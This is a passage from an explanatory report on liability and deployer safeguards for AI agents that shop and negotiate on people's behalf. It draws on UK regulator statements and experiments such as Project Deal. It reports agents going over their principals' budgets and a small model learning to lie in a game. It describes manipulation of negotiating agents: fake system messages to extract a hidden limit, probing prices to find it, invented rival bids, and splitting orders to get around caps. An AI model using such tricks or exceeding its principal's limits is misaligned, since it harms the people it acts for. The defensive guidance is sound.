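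The rules are less settled for a personal agent that shops on a consumer's behalf. In October 2026, the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications said in a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) that organisations that deploy agents remain responsible for their use and for compliance with existing law (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). In April, however, the forum had warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control (MLex, 2026, *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators*). These positions are compatible because existing law can apply in full while a customer struggles to establish which of several agents, and which company behind it, caused the loss.

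Suppose a consumer's agent pays £95 for something it could have bought for £80. If the consumer had set a limit of £90, the provider may be liable. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* includes an example of an agent that shops and negotiates, and lists clear liability for acting outside the customer's instructions among the safeguards. But the CMA calls the example illustrative, so the list is advice and doesn't settle the law. If the limit was £100 and the agent merely bargained badly, the official guidance doesn't make anyone else responsible, so the consumer probably bears the loss. The provider would face more legal risk if it had hidden a commission or overstated what the agent could do.

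UK consumers can cancel many online purchases because they have changed their minds, without having to prove that an agent was at fault. This right doesn't help people who sold too cheaply, and it doesn't cover purchases from private individuals, so it wouldn't apply to any of the trades in Project Deal. Firms that buy from other firms don't have it either. An ordinary contract binds both sides even if one got a poor price, so a firm whose agent overpays will usually bear the loss unless its contract with the agent's supplier shifts some of it.

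Suppliers' terms therefore matter. When Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) repeated that terms must be fair and consumer information clear. *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that Meta had changed its consumer terms after talks with the regulator. It also advises firms that use someone else's agent to settle by contract who may switch on new functions. For example, a retailer might accept an agent that checks order status but want to assess separately one that can request refunds.

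Financial firms will have to decide how to treat their customers' agents as well as their own. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects them to work out when they are dealing with an agent, what it has permission to do, and what liabilities they take on by accepting its payments, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. In the United States, Representative Bill Foster said in June 2026 that he worried about whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

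### What a deployer can do now

Since the principal will often bear the loss, the cheapest protection is to prevent it. A deployer can start by enforcing the reservation price, the worst price the principal would accept, in ordinary software that controls the payment. A limit written only in the prompt isn't reliable, because even capable buyers sometimes went over budget in the haggling experiments. Software that refuses any payment above the limit prevents this regardless of the model's output.

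It also helps if the model doesn't know the limit, because sellers can get it to reveal what it knows. One agent in the negotiation competition did this with a fake system message. The software could answer yes or no to each price the model proposes, but the number of answers needs a cap. Otherwise, a seller who knows that the limit is a whole number between 60 and 100 could find it with at most six answers by persuading the agent to keep trying prices and report the results.

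An agent with a spending limit of 100 can still pay 95 when another seller has quoted 85. The deployer can lower the limit to the best quote from another seller, and can block payment until several quotes have arrived, which addresses agents' habit of taking the first proposal. No experiment covered here has compared agents with and without such controls, so the likely saving is unknown.

Before launch, the deployer should test the agent against opponents that adapt. Testing against a bot that always defects is an easy first check, but it would have missed the lie about rock, paper and scissors, which a small model found through inexpensive practice. The deployer can also test the agent with reworded versions of tricks that have worked elsewhere, such as fake awards, invented rival bids and false system messages. If the agent resists one kind of trick in all 300 independent attempts, its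 true failure rate against that trick is probably below 1%, but its failure rate against untested tricks remains unknown.

The payoff study adds that the test should use the same currency, price range, language and persona line as the live agent. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Another safeguard is to require human approval for transactions above a set amount. The agents in Project Deal traded without it, though Anthropic says in a footnote that this doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should work in the real world. One employee ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake he would have caught if asked to approve the deal. Consumers seem to want a say. In one survey in a DRCF report, 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*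 (2026).

Approval works less well against slightly bad prices. People with the weaker model in Project Deal didn't notice their worse prices, so simply asking them to confirm a purchase would probably not have helped. The approver needs something to compare the price with, such as other quotes or recent sales. NDTV Profit's *AI Agents Are Gaining Power. Who Governs Them?* argues that workplace approval means little unless the person has enough information, time and authority to object. An employee who must approve hundreds of actions will soon stop reading them.

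The limit should apply to the running total as well as to each deal, or a seller can get around it by splitting one large order into several small ones. The approver also shouldn't be another copy of the same model, because it may be just as lenient, as the AI manager in Anthropic's shop was.

People should know which model represents them, because a provider that switches to a cheaper model can shift losses onto its users without their noticing. In its guidance, the CMA asks businesses to tell customers that they are dealing with AI when this might affect their decisions, but it doesn't ask businesses to name the model. Nobody has tested whether people who know the model would choose better or pay for a stronger one.

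A deployer has a reason not to disclose which model its agent uses, because a counterpart that knows the model can practise on a copy beforehand. The counterpart does need to know that it is dealing with an agent, whom the agent acts for and what the agent may agree to, but none of this requires naming the model. A practised counterpart may still recognise the model from the way it writes or bargains, so the deployer should assume that the name will become known.
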